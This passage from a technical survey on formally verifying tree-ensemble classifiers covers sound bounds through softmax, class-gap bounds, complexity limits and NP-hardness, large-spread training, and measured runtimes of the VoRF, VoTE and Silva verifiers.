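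The procedure is sound. A call can return Pass in two ways. If the property checker gave the answer directly, the bounds contain the model's true outputs on X and the requirement allows all of them. Otherwise, every piece of X returned Pass. The leaf boxes of a tree cover the whole input space, so the pieces cover X, and the model meets the requirement on X because it does so on each piece. The argument is by induction from the deepest calls, where Y holds a single exact output, up to the first call. A Fail always comes from a non-empty region where the model breaks the requirement at every point.

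The recursion terminates because each split uses up one tree, which limits the depth to B. Each call makes at most L further calls, so the total number of calls is at most 1 + L + L^2 + ... + L^B, which is finite but can be enormous.

*Completeness.* After the last tree, Y contains one value, so if the requirement allows the same outputs throughout the starting region, the property checker can return only Pass or Fail.

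The three rules may not settle a box if the required limit varies inside it. Suppose the braking score had to be at least s/20 − r. A single output could then be acceptable at one end of a box and too low at the other, and the rules would give Unsure with no trees left to split. The checker must instead compare the output with the strictest limit in the box, which for this formula is at the highest speed and shortest distance.

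If the bounds are inconclusive until the last tree, abstraction-refinement goes through the same classes as the exact check and also computes the bounds. Its advantage depends on how early the bounds become conclusive, and finding that out requires timed experiments.

### Softmax does not preserve order

The proof for output bounds requires p to preserve order. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* states this condition in its theorem but wrongly counts softmax among the functions that meet it. Changing the scores from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the softmax probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.73, 0.27), so the second probability falls even though neither score does.

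The mix-up probably comes from the word "monotonic". The paper cites *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (Gao and Pavel, 2017), which proves that softmax is a monotone operator. This means that for any two lists of scores z and z′, multiplying each output's change by the matching score's change and adding the products gives a total of at least zero. From (0, 0) to (1, 0), the outputs change by +0.23 and −0.23 and the scores by 1 and 0, so the total is 0.23 × 1 − 0.23 × 0 = 0.23. The condition holds even though the second output falls. The proof of the output bounds needs a different property.

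*CreINNs* (2024), a paper on neural networks that output a range of probabilities for each class, illustrates the error with a numerical example. Three scores range from 0 to 1, −1 to 0, and 1 to 3. The table compares the softmax of all the lower ends and the softmax of all the upper ends with the correct range for each class.

| Class | Score | Softmax of lower ends | Softmax of upper ends | Correct range |
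|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.245 | 0.114 | 0.045 to 0.468 |
| 2 | −1 to 0 | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.016 to 0.212 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 0.665 | 0.844 | 0.422 to 0.936 |

For classes 1 and 2, the supposed upper limit is below the lower one, and a programmer would probably notice. Class 3 is more dangerous because its range of 0.665 to 0.844 looks reasonable. If the probability of class 3 must never exceed 0.9, a verifier using this range would be unsound, because it would return Pass even though the scores (0, −1, 3) give 0.936.

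To derive correct bounds, divide the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by e^(yi). The probability of class i becomes

1 / (1 + the sum of e^(yj − yi) over all other classes j).

Raising yi makes every exponent smaller and so raises the probability, while raising any other score lowers it. The highest probability comes from the upper bound on yi and the lower bounds on all other scores, and the lowest comes from the opposite choice. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), a paper on language models, uses the same rule. For class 3 in the table, the scores (0, −1, 3) give the highest probability and (1, 0, 1) give the lowest.

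A cruder method divides the largest value of the original fraction's numerator by the smallest value of its denominator. This is sound, but *FullCert* (2024), a paper on certifying neural networks, points out that the formula then uses two different values for the score of class i. For class 3, the method gives an upper limit of about 4.9, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The claim about softmax still appears in the March 2020 revision of the tree-ensemble paper, which *Science of Computer Programming* published that year. The paper's results for boosted models do not depend on the claim, because Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked these models with the exact method, which applies softmax to one known list of sums at a time and needs no bounds. The method did not finish checking the boosted models for handwritten digits, so the range requirement remained unproved for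 them.

Proving that softmax outputs lie between 0 and 1 requires no search, because every exponential is positive and the numerator is one of the terms added up in the denominator. Only a numerical fault can produce a result outside this range. In 32-bit arithmetic, e^z becomes infinite once z exceeds about 88, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN (not a number). Bounds on the raw sums, before softmax is applied, can rule this out if they show that the sums stay well below 88.

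The softmax formula in Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's abstraction-refinement paper contains a misprint. The denominator adds up the scores themselves instead of their exponentials, so a program that followed it literally would divide by zero for the scores 1 and −1.

### Bounding the gap between two classes

To check a predicted class, a verifier only has to show that the required class always scores higher than each other class. For example, suppose class 1 is required and a boosted model has one tree with two leaves, whose scores for classes 1 and 2 are (3, 2) and (1, 0). The score of class 1 lies between 1 and 3, and that of class 2 between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so a verifier that bounds each score separately returns Unsure. A verifier that bounds the difference between the scores can prove the requirement, because class 1 scores exactly 1 higher on both leaves.

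Gap bounds are always at least as tight as separate bounds. On any leaf, the score of class i is at least the tree's smallest value for i, and the score of class j is at most the tree's largest value for j. The gap on that leaf is therefore at least the smallest value for i minus the largest value for j, and summing over the trees preserves this inequality.

In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) write their softmax bounds in terms of score differences. They note that bounds on the differences may be tighter than those derived from separate score bounds. In the one-tree example, separate bounds place the probability of class 1 between 0.27 and 0.95, whereas the score difference of 1 fixes it at 0.73.

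VoTE's 2019 refinement method computes one range per class and so loses this information. A user could recover it before verification by subtracting the required class's value from every class's value in each leaf. This turns the scores into gaps without changing which class wins, and the ordinary bounds then apply to the gaps. It helps only when a single tree holds scores for several classes, as in random forests. If each class has its own trees, the gap is still bounded using the smallest value of one tree and the largest value of another, and the verifier has to split the region to tighten the bound.

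With three or more classes, the required class must outscore every other class. Devos, Cascioli and Davis, in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (2024), report that existing verifiers could analyse only two classes and reduced larger problems to comparisons between pairs of classes. They show that doing this naively can give incorrect results. Checking the required class against only the runner-up at the test point is also a mistake, because a third class may overtake both elsewhere in the region, and a proof by gap bounds avoids this.

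### Rules that compare two inputs

Checking one box at a time cannot show whether a model obeys a rule that compares two inputs. One such rule is the braking model's monotonicity requirement, that its score should never rise when the obstacle moves further away and the speed stays the same.

A verifier can often prove monotonicity one tree at a time. In tree 1 of the braking model, a larger distance can only change the output from +3 to −2 or +1. In tree 2, it either changes nothing or changes +2 to −1. Neither tree's output rises with distance, so their sum cannot rise either, and any order-preserving p keeps this property. To check a single tree, a program compares pairs of leaves. If the boxes of two leaves overlap in every input except distance, the leaf with the larger distances must not have the larger value. A tree with 1,024 leaves has 523,776 pairs, and the total number of pairs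 grows only in proportion to the number of trees. The earthquake study of sideways ground movement relies on per-tree monotonicity.

The test is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose one tree gives 0 for r ≤ 2 and 1 above, while another gives 5 for r ≤ 2 and 0 above. The first tree's output rises with distance, but the sum falls from 5 to 1. A verifier that checked each tree separately would have to return Unsure.

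It could then analyse two copies of the model together. The copies share all inputs except distance, which is r in the first copy and r′ in the second, and the trees of the first copy enter the sum with a minus sign. The result is an ensemble of 2B trees, twice as many as in the original model, over n + 1 inputs. Its output is the change in score when the distance goes from r to r′. The requirement is that this change is at most 0 whenever r′ ≥ r. The condition r′ ≥ r does not describe a box, so the property checker also has to return Pass for any region that contains no pair that satisfies it.

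### Robustness everywhere

No useful model with continuous inputs can be locally robust at every point. Suppose the model assigns different classes to points a and b, and all points between them are possible. The straight line from a to b can be divided into steps that change each input by less than ε. The class must change during at least one step, and the two ends of that step are a counterexample to local robustness. This holds for any ε above 0 and any model with two classes, however well trained.

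Zhao and colleagues use definitions that avoid this with a confidence threshold κ. A classifier is globally ε-κ-robust if, for every input x on which its confidence exceeds κ, all inputs within ε of x receive the same class as x. In a two-class model, the confidence is the probability of the more likely class, so it is at least 0.5. A related fairness definition also allows sensitive attributes such as race to change by any amount. The applicant in their loan example gets a summed score of 2.27 and a confidence of about 0.91, so the requirement covers this applicant if κ is 0.9 but not if it is 0.95.

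The confidence threshold κ helps if confidence drops before the decision changes. This may not happen in a tree ensemble, because the output jumps at each split threshold. If the sigmoid function turned the braking score into a probability of braking, the model's confidence would be 0.993 at r = 2, s = 50, where the score is 5. Just beyond r = 2 the score is 0, and the model no longer brakes. This counterexample remains however small the margin is. Setting κ to 0.994 would remove it, but the model never reaches that confidence, so the requirement would cover no inputs. In a boosted model with hundreds of trees, the sum usually changes by less at each split threshold, which makes a useful κ easier to find.

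A verifier can check the threshold version on pairs of equivalence classes. Two classes with different predictions break the requirement if at least one has a confidence above κ and the gap between their boxes is smaller than ε for every input. The braking model has 21 pairs, but a model with a million classes has about 500 billion. Zhao and colleagues therefore write a formula whose solutions are exactly the pairs of boxes that contain counterexamples, and use an SMT solver to search for them instead of checking the pairs one by one.

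## How the number of classes grows with inputs, trees and depth

An exact verifier may have to visit every equivalence class, so its running time depends on how many classes the model has. The number can't be read directly from the model file, but simple formulas give an upper bound. These formulas also show why an extra input, tree or level can make verification much harder.

### Limits on the number of classes

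Each class comes from one feasible combination of paths, one per tree, so an ensemble of B trees with at most L leaves each has at most L^B classes. Full trees of depth d have 2^d leaves each, so the limit is 2^(dB). For 25 trees of depth 10, this is 2^250, or about 2 × 10^75.

For deep trees, the limit with L can be much smaller, because every leaf needs at least one training example. The forests for predicting vehicle collisions in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* were trained on 30,000 examples, so a tree of depth 20 had at most 30,000 leaves, although its depth allows 2^20 = 1,048,576. With 25 such trees, the limit falls from about 3 × 10^150 to about 10^112.

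The threshold grid also limits the number of classes, because every class consists of one or more whole grid cells. There are therefore at most (k1 + 1) × ... × (kn + 1) classes, where ki is the number of different thresholds for input i. The 25 full trees of depth 10 contain 25 × 1,023 = 25,575 tests. If these are spread evenly over six inputs, there are about 4,263 thresholds per input and 6 × 10^21 cells. An even spread gives the most cells, because a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal.

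*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* bounds the time for an exact robustness check rather than the number of classes. Up to a constant factor, the time is at most the smaller of L^B and (2BL)^n. The second expression comes from treating the BL leaves as boxes in n dimensions and applying a known bound on the number of groups of mutually overlapping boxes. For fixed n, (2BL)^n is polynomial in the number and size of the trees. The grid also shows that the check takes polynomial time for fixed n without using graph theory, because a program can run the model once in each cell and there are always fewer than (2BL)^n cells.

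The table compares the limits for 25 full trees of depth 10 with six inputs, as in the collision problem, and with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of the handwritten digit images.

| Limit | Formula | n = 6 | n = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path combinations | L^B | 2 × 10^75 | 2 × 10^75 |
| Grid cells, evenly spread thresholds | (B(L − 1)/n + 1)^n | 6 × 10^21 | about 10^1197 |
| Time for an exact check | (2BL)^n | 2 × 10^28 | about 10^3692 |

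With six inputs, the grid reduces the limit by more than 50 orders of magnitude, but with 784 inputs it does not reduce it at all. If the thresholds are evenly spread, the two limits are equal when the number of inputs n equals the number of trees B, because the grid formula then becomes L^B, the limit from path combinations. The grid limit is smaller when there are fewer inputs than trees and larger when there are more.

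A polynomial limit can still be far too large in practice. Evaluating the model in 6 × 10^21 cells at a billion cells per second would take about 190,000 years. However, only thresholds inside the region that a requirement covers count towards the limit. If the region spans a tenth of each input's range and the thresholds are evenly spread, the limit for six inputs falls by a factor of about a million. Inputs that the requirement holds fixed do not increase the limit. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used this in their digit experiments by varying only a 5 × 5 pixel window at a time, so at most 25 of the 784 inputs could change at once.

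### Why shared inputs keep the number down

Two leaves can contradict each other only if both restrict the same input. So if no two trees test the same input, every combination of paths is feasible, and the ensemble has exactly L^B classes.

Decision stumps, which are trees with a single test, show how the number of classes depends on which inputs the trees test. Twenty-five stumps have 2^25 = 33,554,432 path combinations. If each stump tests a different input, all of these are feasible. If all 25 test the same input at different thresholds, the thresholds divide its range into 26 intervals, so there are only 26 classes. If the stumps share six inputs as evenly as possible, one input has five thresholds and the others have four, which gives 6 × 5^5 = 18,750 classes.

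Shared inputs also change how the limit grows. For full trees of depth 10, each added tree multiplies the number of path combinations by 1,024. With six inputs, the grid limit grows by a factor of about 63 from one tree to two, but only by about 1.27 from 25 trees to 26. Adding a level to all 25 trees has a larger effect than adding a tree, because it roughly doubles the number of thresholds. It multiplies the number of path combinations by 2^25 and the grid limit by about 2^6 = 64.

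This agrees with Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's class counts. On the collision problem, each added tree increased the count by a smaller factor than the one before, but on the digits the growth showed no sign of slowing, and the program could not finish with more than four trees. They attribute this to the digit trees sharing few inputs.

### Why no method is fast on every ensemble

Even a verifier that avoids listing the classes probably can't be fast on every tree ensemble. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that deciding whether some input gives a tree ensemble a positive output is NP-complete. This means that a proposed input is easy to check, but a fast general method for deciding whether one exists would also solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Such a method exists only if P = NP, which most computer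 scientists doubt.

The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, already known to be NP-complete, into a tree ensemble. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. The translation works as follows:

1. Each variable becomes an input, and a value above 0.5 stands for true.
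2. Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables one after another. The tree has four leaves, and only one of them corresponds to a false clause.
3. With m clauses, the leaf for the false clause has the value −m, and the other three leaves have the value 1.

If every clause holds, the trees add up to m. If at least one clause is false, its tree contributes −m and the other m − 1 trees contribute at most 1 each, so the sum is at most −1. The ensemble therefore has a positive output for some input exactly when the 3-SAT puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether the output is never above 0 could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

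These trees have depth 3. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) states the result for depth 2 and above. A small variation on the proof confirms this. Each tree represents a clause with two variables and outputs 1 if the clause holds and 0 if not. Deciding whether the sum of the outputs can reach a given number is then Max-2-SAT, which is also NP-complete.

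The result is consistent with the polynomial limits for fixed n, because the translation adds an input for every variable and a tree for every clause. Each tree has only four leaves, so the difficulty comes from combining many small trees over many inputs. If the number of trees or the number of inputs is fixed, the limits in the table are polynomial in everything else.

A counterexample is a short proof that an ensemble violates a requirement, but no known method gives a short, easily checked proof for every ensemble that meets the requirement.

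Researchers have found the same difficulty for other requirements. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, study inputs at which the output jumps one way and then back as a single variable rises. In their example, a model rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. They prove that finding such a glitch is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, report that an earlier paper proved NP-hardness for sensitivity, the question of whether a change to selected inputs, such as race or age, can alter the output by more than a set amount while all other inputs stay the same. (An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete ones.)

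Counting violations is even harder than finding one. Naik and colleagues count the grid cells from which such a change is possible. They compare this with logical formulas, where programs that search for one solution routinely handle millions of variables, but programs that count all solutions handle far fewer.

### What hardness means for a particular model

NP-completeness describes how the work grows over all possible ensembles, so it does not show that any particular trained model is hard to verify. Kantchelian and colleagues note that the ensembles produced by common training methods may be easy in practice. Chandra and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Their solver-based tool handled most cases with up to 1,000 trees, depth 8 and hundreds of inputs within about an hour and a half.

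Verification difficulty can also vary greatly between models of similar kinds. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) ran SILVA, an exact robustness verifier, on 500 images for each of two tasks. SILVA took 3 seconds on the model that tells the digits 2 and 6 apart, at the largest margin, and 3,448 seconds on the model that tells T-shirts from dresses, at a smaller margin. They have no clear explanation for why the digit model was so easy to verify.

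An engineer with one finished model needs only one successful run, and the resulting proof is as valid as any other. But hardness rules out a guarantee in advance that verification will finish quickly. A model verified in a minute may take days to verify after retraining on new data, so a development plan that requires a new proof for each version could stall without warning.

The hardness result also does not apply to methods that may answer Unsure, such as output bounds, which are quick to compute for any ensemble. A general verifier cannot be sound, complete and always fast unless P = NP. Verifiers for safety arguments have to be sound, so their developers must give up completeness, give up guaranteed speed, or restrict the models.

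### Single trees and stumps

Some restricted kinds of model are easy to check only for certain measures of change to the inputs. Local robustness, as defined earlier, limits the largest change to any one input, which is the L∞ norm of the change. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the L0 norm counts how many inputs change.

A single tree is easy to verify under all four norms. For each leaf with a different decision, the verifier finds the smallest change that moves the point into the leaf's box. An input already inside its interval stays the same, and any other input moves to the nearer end of its interval. The smallest of these changes is the exact margin of the decision.

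When tree 1 of the braking model is used on its own, a positive value means "brake". At r = 1 and s = 70, its value is +3. The only leaf whose value does not mean "brake" has the value −2 and requires r > 2 and s ≤ 60, so changing the decision requires r to rise by just over 1 and s to fall by 10. The size of this change is about 10 under L∞, 11 under L1, 10.05 under L2 and 2 under L0. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* gives a method for L∞ that takes time proportional to the size of the tree, and Wang and colleagues extended the idea to the other norms.

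Sums of stumps are easy to verify under some norms and hard under others. Each stump tests one input, so grouping the stumps by input lets us write the model as g1(x1) + ... + gn(xn), where each g is a step function. Under L∞, each input can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the verifier can find the lowest value of each step function within that range and add them up. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses this method to compute the exact error under attack.

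Suppose such a model has a score of 10 and brakes when the score is positive. Three inputs can each cross one threshold by changing by 3, 4 and 5, which lowers the score by 4, 5 and 6 respectively.

- Under L∞ with a margin of 5, all three inputs can cross at once, and the score falls by 15.
- Under L0 with two changes allowed, the attacker picks the two largest drops, and the score falls by 11.
- Under L1 with a total change of 8, the attacker must choose which thresholds are worth the cost.

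The choice under L1 is a knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited size. A simple rule that first takes the changes that lower the score most per unit picks the changes of 3 and 4. These lower the score by only 9, so the model still brakes. The changes of 3 and 5 use the whole budget and lower the score to 0, so a verifier that used the simple rule would wrongly report the decision as robust. Wang and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete for every norm strictly between L0 and L∞, including L1 and L2.

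### Ensembles with widely spaced thresholds

Tree ensembles are generally hard to verify because a change that makes one tree give the wrong answer may prevent the attacker from doing the same to another. For example, one tree may be wrong only if an input falls, and another only if the same input rises. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) proposes training models in which this cannot happen. In the paper, an ensemble is large-spread for a margin ε if any two thresholds for the same input in different trees are more than 2ε apart.

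In a large-spread model, an input that can move by at most ε covers an interval of length 2ε, which can contain thresholds from at most one tree. The changes that fool different trees therefore affect different inputs, so an attacker can combine them without interference. In the braking model, the distance thresholds are 2 in tree 1 and 5 in tree 2, and the speed thresholds are 60 and 40. The smallest gap is 3, so the model is large-spread for any margin below 1.5.

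For trees that vote on one of two classes, verification is then simple under every norm. The verifier finds the smallest change that makes each tree vote wrongly, sorts these changes by size, and combines just enough of the smallest to give a wrong majority. Suppose there are five trees, and the smallest changes, each to one input, are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6. Three wrong votes require a combined change of size 5 under L1 (1 + 2 + 2), 3 under L2 (the square root of 1 + 4 + 4), and 2 under L∞ (the largest of the three). If that size exceeds ε, the ensemble is robust at that point. For B trees, the check takes time proportional to the number of nodes plus B log B for the sorting.

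The method requires equally weighted votes, so it does not cover boosted models or forests that average probabilities, where the trees contribute numbers of different sizes. Calzavara and colleagues addressed such sums in their 2024 paper. Under L∞ the check is even simpler than for voting. The verifier adds up the values of the worst leaf that the point can reach in each tree. These sums are the ordinary output bounds for the region, and they are exact in a large-spread ensemble because one input can reach all the worst leaves at once.

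Under L1, L2 and similar norms, the attacker must again weigh each change's gain against how much of the perturbation budget it uses, and the problem is NP-hard even for large-spread boosted models. The paper gives an algorithm that fills in a table of the best gain for each possible budget, and its running time grows with the number of small steps in the budget. Rounding the distances down and the budget up keeps the table small and the check sound, but the check may then report some robust points as vulnerable.

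The 2024 paper also claims NP-hardness for L0, but the proof does not work. It represents a whole number s by a tree with s inputs and s levels, so a 30-digit number would need a tree far too large to build. The paper's own algorithm solves the L0 case in polynomial time. Its running time is proportional to the number of leaves times the number of inputs the attacker may change, which is at most n.

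The table summarises the results for two classes.

| Model | L∞ | L1, L2 and similar | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Sum of stumps | Polynomial | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Large-spread, voting | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Large-spread, boosted | Polynomial | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Any ensemble of depth 2 or more | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

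### What the spacing costs

Ordinary training does not produce large-spread ensembles. In the 2023 experiments, any two trees from a standard random forest violated the large-spread condition, because the trees used the same important inputs and often the same thresholds. Selecting a large-spread subset of a given size from a forest is NP-hard. Calzavara and colleagues therefore add trees one at a time, choosing those with the fewest conflicts, and push conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. For larger ensembles, they can also divide the inputs into groups and train part of the forest on each group.

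The accuracy loss was at most 0.03 in most of the 2023 tests, but larger on some tasks. On REWEMA, a malware detection task, a standard forest of 101 trees classified 98% of the test set correctly, and the large-spread version 88 to 89%. At the smallest margin, the restriction raised the share of robust points only from 88% to 89%, so easier verification would be almost the only benefit to the developer. On the digit images, the restriction did not reduce accuracy, and at the largest margin it raised robustness from between 62% and 72% to 94%. The standard forest's figure is a range because SILVA ran out of time on some points.

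Restricting thresholds reduced accuracy less in boosted ensembles than in forests, perhaps because later trees can correct the errors of earlier ones. The 2024 training method extends the LightGBM library so that, once a tree uses a threshold, later trees cannot use any other threshold too close to it. Under L∞, accuracy matched that of ordinary boosted models to two decimal places on all three tasks, and under L0 and L1 it fell by at most 0.03. However, the three tasks did not include REWEMA, where the restriction had reduced the accuracy of forests the most.

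All of these tasks have at least 254 inputs, and the L∞ margins are at most 0.03 on the digits and below 0.001 on the spam data. The condition is harder to meet with few inputs and wide margins. If an input ranges from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.05, as in the collision study, at most ten trees can use that input, and a tree with thresholds spread over the whole range would prevent any other tree from using it. Under L0, no two trees can share an input, because an attacker may change it by any amount. Listing the classes therefore works best with few inputs, and large-spread training suits problems with so many inputs that the classes can't be listed.

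The easy checks also apply only to small changes around a given point. A domain rule such as "brake whenever the obstacle is within 20 metres" covers a wide region that may contain thresholds from many trees. The trees can then interfere with each other again, so the verifier needs a general method.

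## Measured running times of enumeration and refinement

Formulas give only upper limits on the number of classes, so researchers have to time a tool on trained models to find out how long verification takes in practice. The main timings for enumeration and abstraction-refinement date from 2018 to 2021 and come from two groups, in Linköping and Padua.

Nearly all of these experiments check local robustness at every point of a test set, so each running time covers thousands of separate checks. A check ends early if the tool finds an input that the model misclassifies, so a model that often fails can take less time to check than one of the same size that passes.

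The collision problem, one of two that recur, has six inputs describing the relative position, speed, direction and rotation of two vehicles. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani generated the data with a simulator from an earlier study of neural networks, and used ten times as many training examples as that study so that the trees could grow large. Most inputs range from 0 to 1, and the margin is 0.05.

The digit problem uses MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 255. The margin is 1, so every pixel can become one step lighter or darker. The Linköping experiments of 2018 and 2019 reserved 15% of the images for testing and ran on an Intel Core i5 2500K, a desktop processor from 2011, with 16 GB of memory.

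### Enumeration with six inputs

VoRF, the 2018 tool, enumerated classes without computing any bounds for the robustness check. Its running times on the collision forests were as follows.

| Trees | Time at depth 10 (s) | Accuracy at depth 10 | Time at depth 20 (s) | Accuracy at depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 90.5% | 3 | 94.0% |
| 15 | 11 | 90.3% | 77 | 94.1% |
| 20 | 84 | 90.4% | 930 | 94.2% |
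| 25 | 449 | 90.0% | 5,499 | 94.5% |

At depth 10, successive additions of five trees multiplied the running time by about 11, 8 and 5. This slowing growth matches the class counts on this problem, which also rose by a smaller factor with each added tree. Between 20 and 25 trees, each added tree multiplied the time by about 1.4, although it can multiply the number of path combinations by 1,024. At that rate, a computer ten times as fast could handle only about seven more trees in the same time.

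At depth 20, going from 10 trees to 25 improved the model only slightly, raising accuracy by half a percentage point and robustness from 28.0% to 29.6%, while the running time rose from 3 seconds to an hour and a half. An engineer who needs a proof would have good reason to stop at 10 trees here.

Running time grew more slowly with depth than the limit 2^(dB). With 25 trees, going from depth 10 to depth 20 multiplies that limit by 2^250, but VoRF's time rose only 12-fold. VoTE, the successor tool, enumerated the classes of 25-tree forests in 4 seconds at depth 5, 285 seconds at depth 10, 1,637 seconds at depth 15 and 2,520 seconds at depth 20. Its time therefore rose about 70-fold from depth 5 to depth 10, but only 1.5-fold from depth 15 to depth 20.

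The likely reason is that the depth setting is a maximum. A branch stops growing when all of its training examples belong to the same class, so in a forest with a limit of 20, many branches end well before level 20. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani list each model's maximum depth but not its number of leaves, so we cannot tell from their timings how the work depends on L.

The 2019 paper that introduced VoTE reports a more extreme case, in which adding noise to the training data raised the running time from 2,520 to 53,387 seconds, or almost 15 hours. The settings were the same, so the extra work must come from the trees trained on the noisy data. In 2018, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had suggested adding noisy examples to make the forests more robust, but doing so may also make robustness much harder to prove.

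Boosted models were faster to enumerate than forests with the same number of trees and the same depth. With 25 trees, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani measured 64 seconds for boosted models and 285 for forests at depth 10, and 576 and 1,637 seconds at depth 15. CatBoost, the library that trained the boosted models, uses the same test at every node on a level of a tree, so a tree of depth 10 has 10 different tests instead of as many as 1,023. If the 250 thresholds of 25 such trees are spread evenly over six inputs, the threshold grid has about 6 × 10^9 cells, compared with 6 × 10^21 for 25 ordinary full trees. The boosted models may therefore have been faster because of how CatBoost builds trees, not because of boosting in general.

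### The gain from the visiting order

When VoTE cuts a box, it visits the smaller slice first, which VoRF did not do. The two tools' enumeration times can be compared because their experiments used the same processor and probably some of the same forests, as several have identical accuracy and robustness figures.

| Problem | Trees | Depth | VoRF (s) | VoTE (s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
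| Collision | 20 | 10 | 84 | 56 | 1.5 |
| Collision | 25 | 10 | 449 | 285 | 1.6 |
| Collision | 25 | 20 | 5,499 | 2,520 | 2.2 |
| Digits, 5 × 5 windows | 25 | 10 | 10,787 | 1,118 | 9.6 |

The ratios include the effect of any differences between the two programs besides the visiting order. The visiting order can save work only on points that fail, and about three quarters of the digit images passed. If it were the only difference, the failing quarter would have to have taken about nine tenths of VoRF's time on the digit forest. This is possible, since VoRF might search for a long time before reaching a violation, but a more efficient implementation could also explain part of the gain.

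### Enumeration with 784 inputs

Listing all the classes failed beyond four trees on the digits. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped the run with five trees of depth 10 after 72 hours.

VoRF could check robustness on the digits only by limiting changes to a 5 × 5 window of pixels and repeating the check as the window moved across the image one pixel at a time. If each pixel either changes or stays the same, a window has 2^25, or about 34 million, noisy versions, and the whole test set has about 10^14. VoRF completed the largest case, 25 trees of depth 20, in 17,411 seconds, almost five hours. Increasing the depth from 10 to 20 at most roughly doubled the time at every forest size.

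Restricting changes to one window at a time weakens the robustness requirement. For the forest with 25 trees of depth 10, 74.8% of the images were robust under this restriction, compared with 25.7% in a later experiment where all pixels could change. A proof for each window covers a local smudge but not faint noise over the whole image.

### What abstraction-refinement saved

In their 2019 experiments, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani ran VoTE on the same models with and without abstraction-refinement. Both methods give exact answers, so any gain in speed does not reduce precision.

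| Problem | Model | Trees | Depth | Enumeration (s) | Refinement (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Forest | 25 | 15 | 1,637 | 2 |
| Collision | Boosted | 25 | 15 | 576 | 5 |
| Digits, windows | Forest | 25 | 10 | 1,118 | 55 |
| Digits, windows | Forest | 50 | 5 | 21,041 | 91 |
| Digits, windows | Boosted | 75 | 10 | 689 | 183 |

The speedup from refinement was largest for forests. Enumeration did not finish within seven hours on the digit forests with 75 trees of depth 5 or on those with 50 or 75 trees of depth 10, but refinement took between 88 and 141 seconds on each.

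For boosted models with windows, refinement was only 1.1 to 3.8 times faster than enumeration. Enumeration already needed little computation because the windows were small, and an image that passes still needs more than 500 separate window checks. A full run makes millions of checks, which may explain why every run in this group took at least 46 seconds.

The remaining experiments let all 784 pixels change at once, which enumeration could not attempt. A dash means that the run did not finish.

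| Trees | Depth | Forest (s) | Boosted (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 7 | 70 |
| 50 | 5 | 851 | 316 |
| 75 | 5 | – | 13,239 |
| 25 | 10 | 12 | 293 |
| 50 | 10 | 7,636 | 23,292 |
| 75 | 10 | – | – |

With refinement, the running time still grew exponentially, but only at larger model sizes. Doubling the forest from 25 to 50 trees multiplied the time by about 120 at depth 5 and by more than 600 at depth 10. Doubling the depth of the 50-tree forest multiplied the time by 9. On these images, doubling the number of trees increased the running time more than doubling the depth did.

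A few images accounted for much of the running time. In one of the longer runs, a single image took 34% of the total. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani concluded that a performance test needs many samples, because a small test may miss the hard cases. A pilot run on a hundred points is therefore a poor guide to the running time for ten thousand.

### Silva

Silva, the exact robustness verifier that Calzavara and colleagues used, comes from *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020). Abstract interpretation analyses a program without running it on every input. It replaces a set of possible values with a simple description that contains them all, such as an interval, and then carries out the program's calculations on the descriptions. VoTE uses this idea to compute its output bounds.

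For a given box, Silva computes the range of each class's score and removes every class that cannot win. Suppose four classes have the ranges 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7 and 1 to 4. Class 3 always scores at least 5, so Silva removes classes 2 and 4. As in VoTE, the box passes if only the original class is left and fails if that class has been removed. Otherwise, Silva splits the box along the leaves of the next tree. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) describes this as stacking the trees into a single tree.

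Silva differs from VoTE mainly in the order of its search. VoTE searches depth-first, whereas Silva searches best-first, estimating how likely each waiting box is to contain a counterexample and taking the most likely one next. The drawback of best-first search is that the program must store all the boxes it has postponed.

Ranzato and Zanella also proved their method sound and complete, and designed it to work with shapes other than boxes. For trees that test the sum or difference of two inputs, for example, it could use octagons, which describe such tests exactly.

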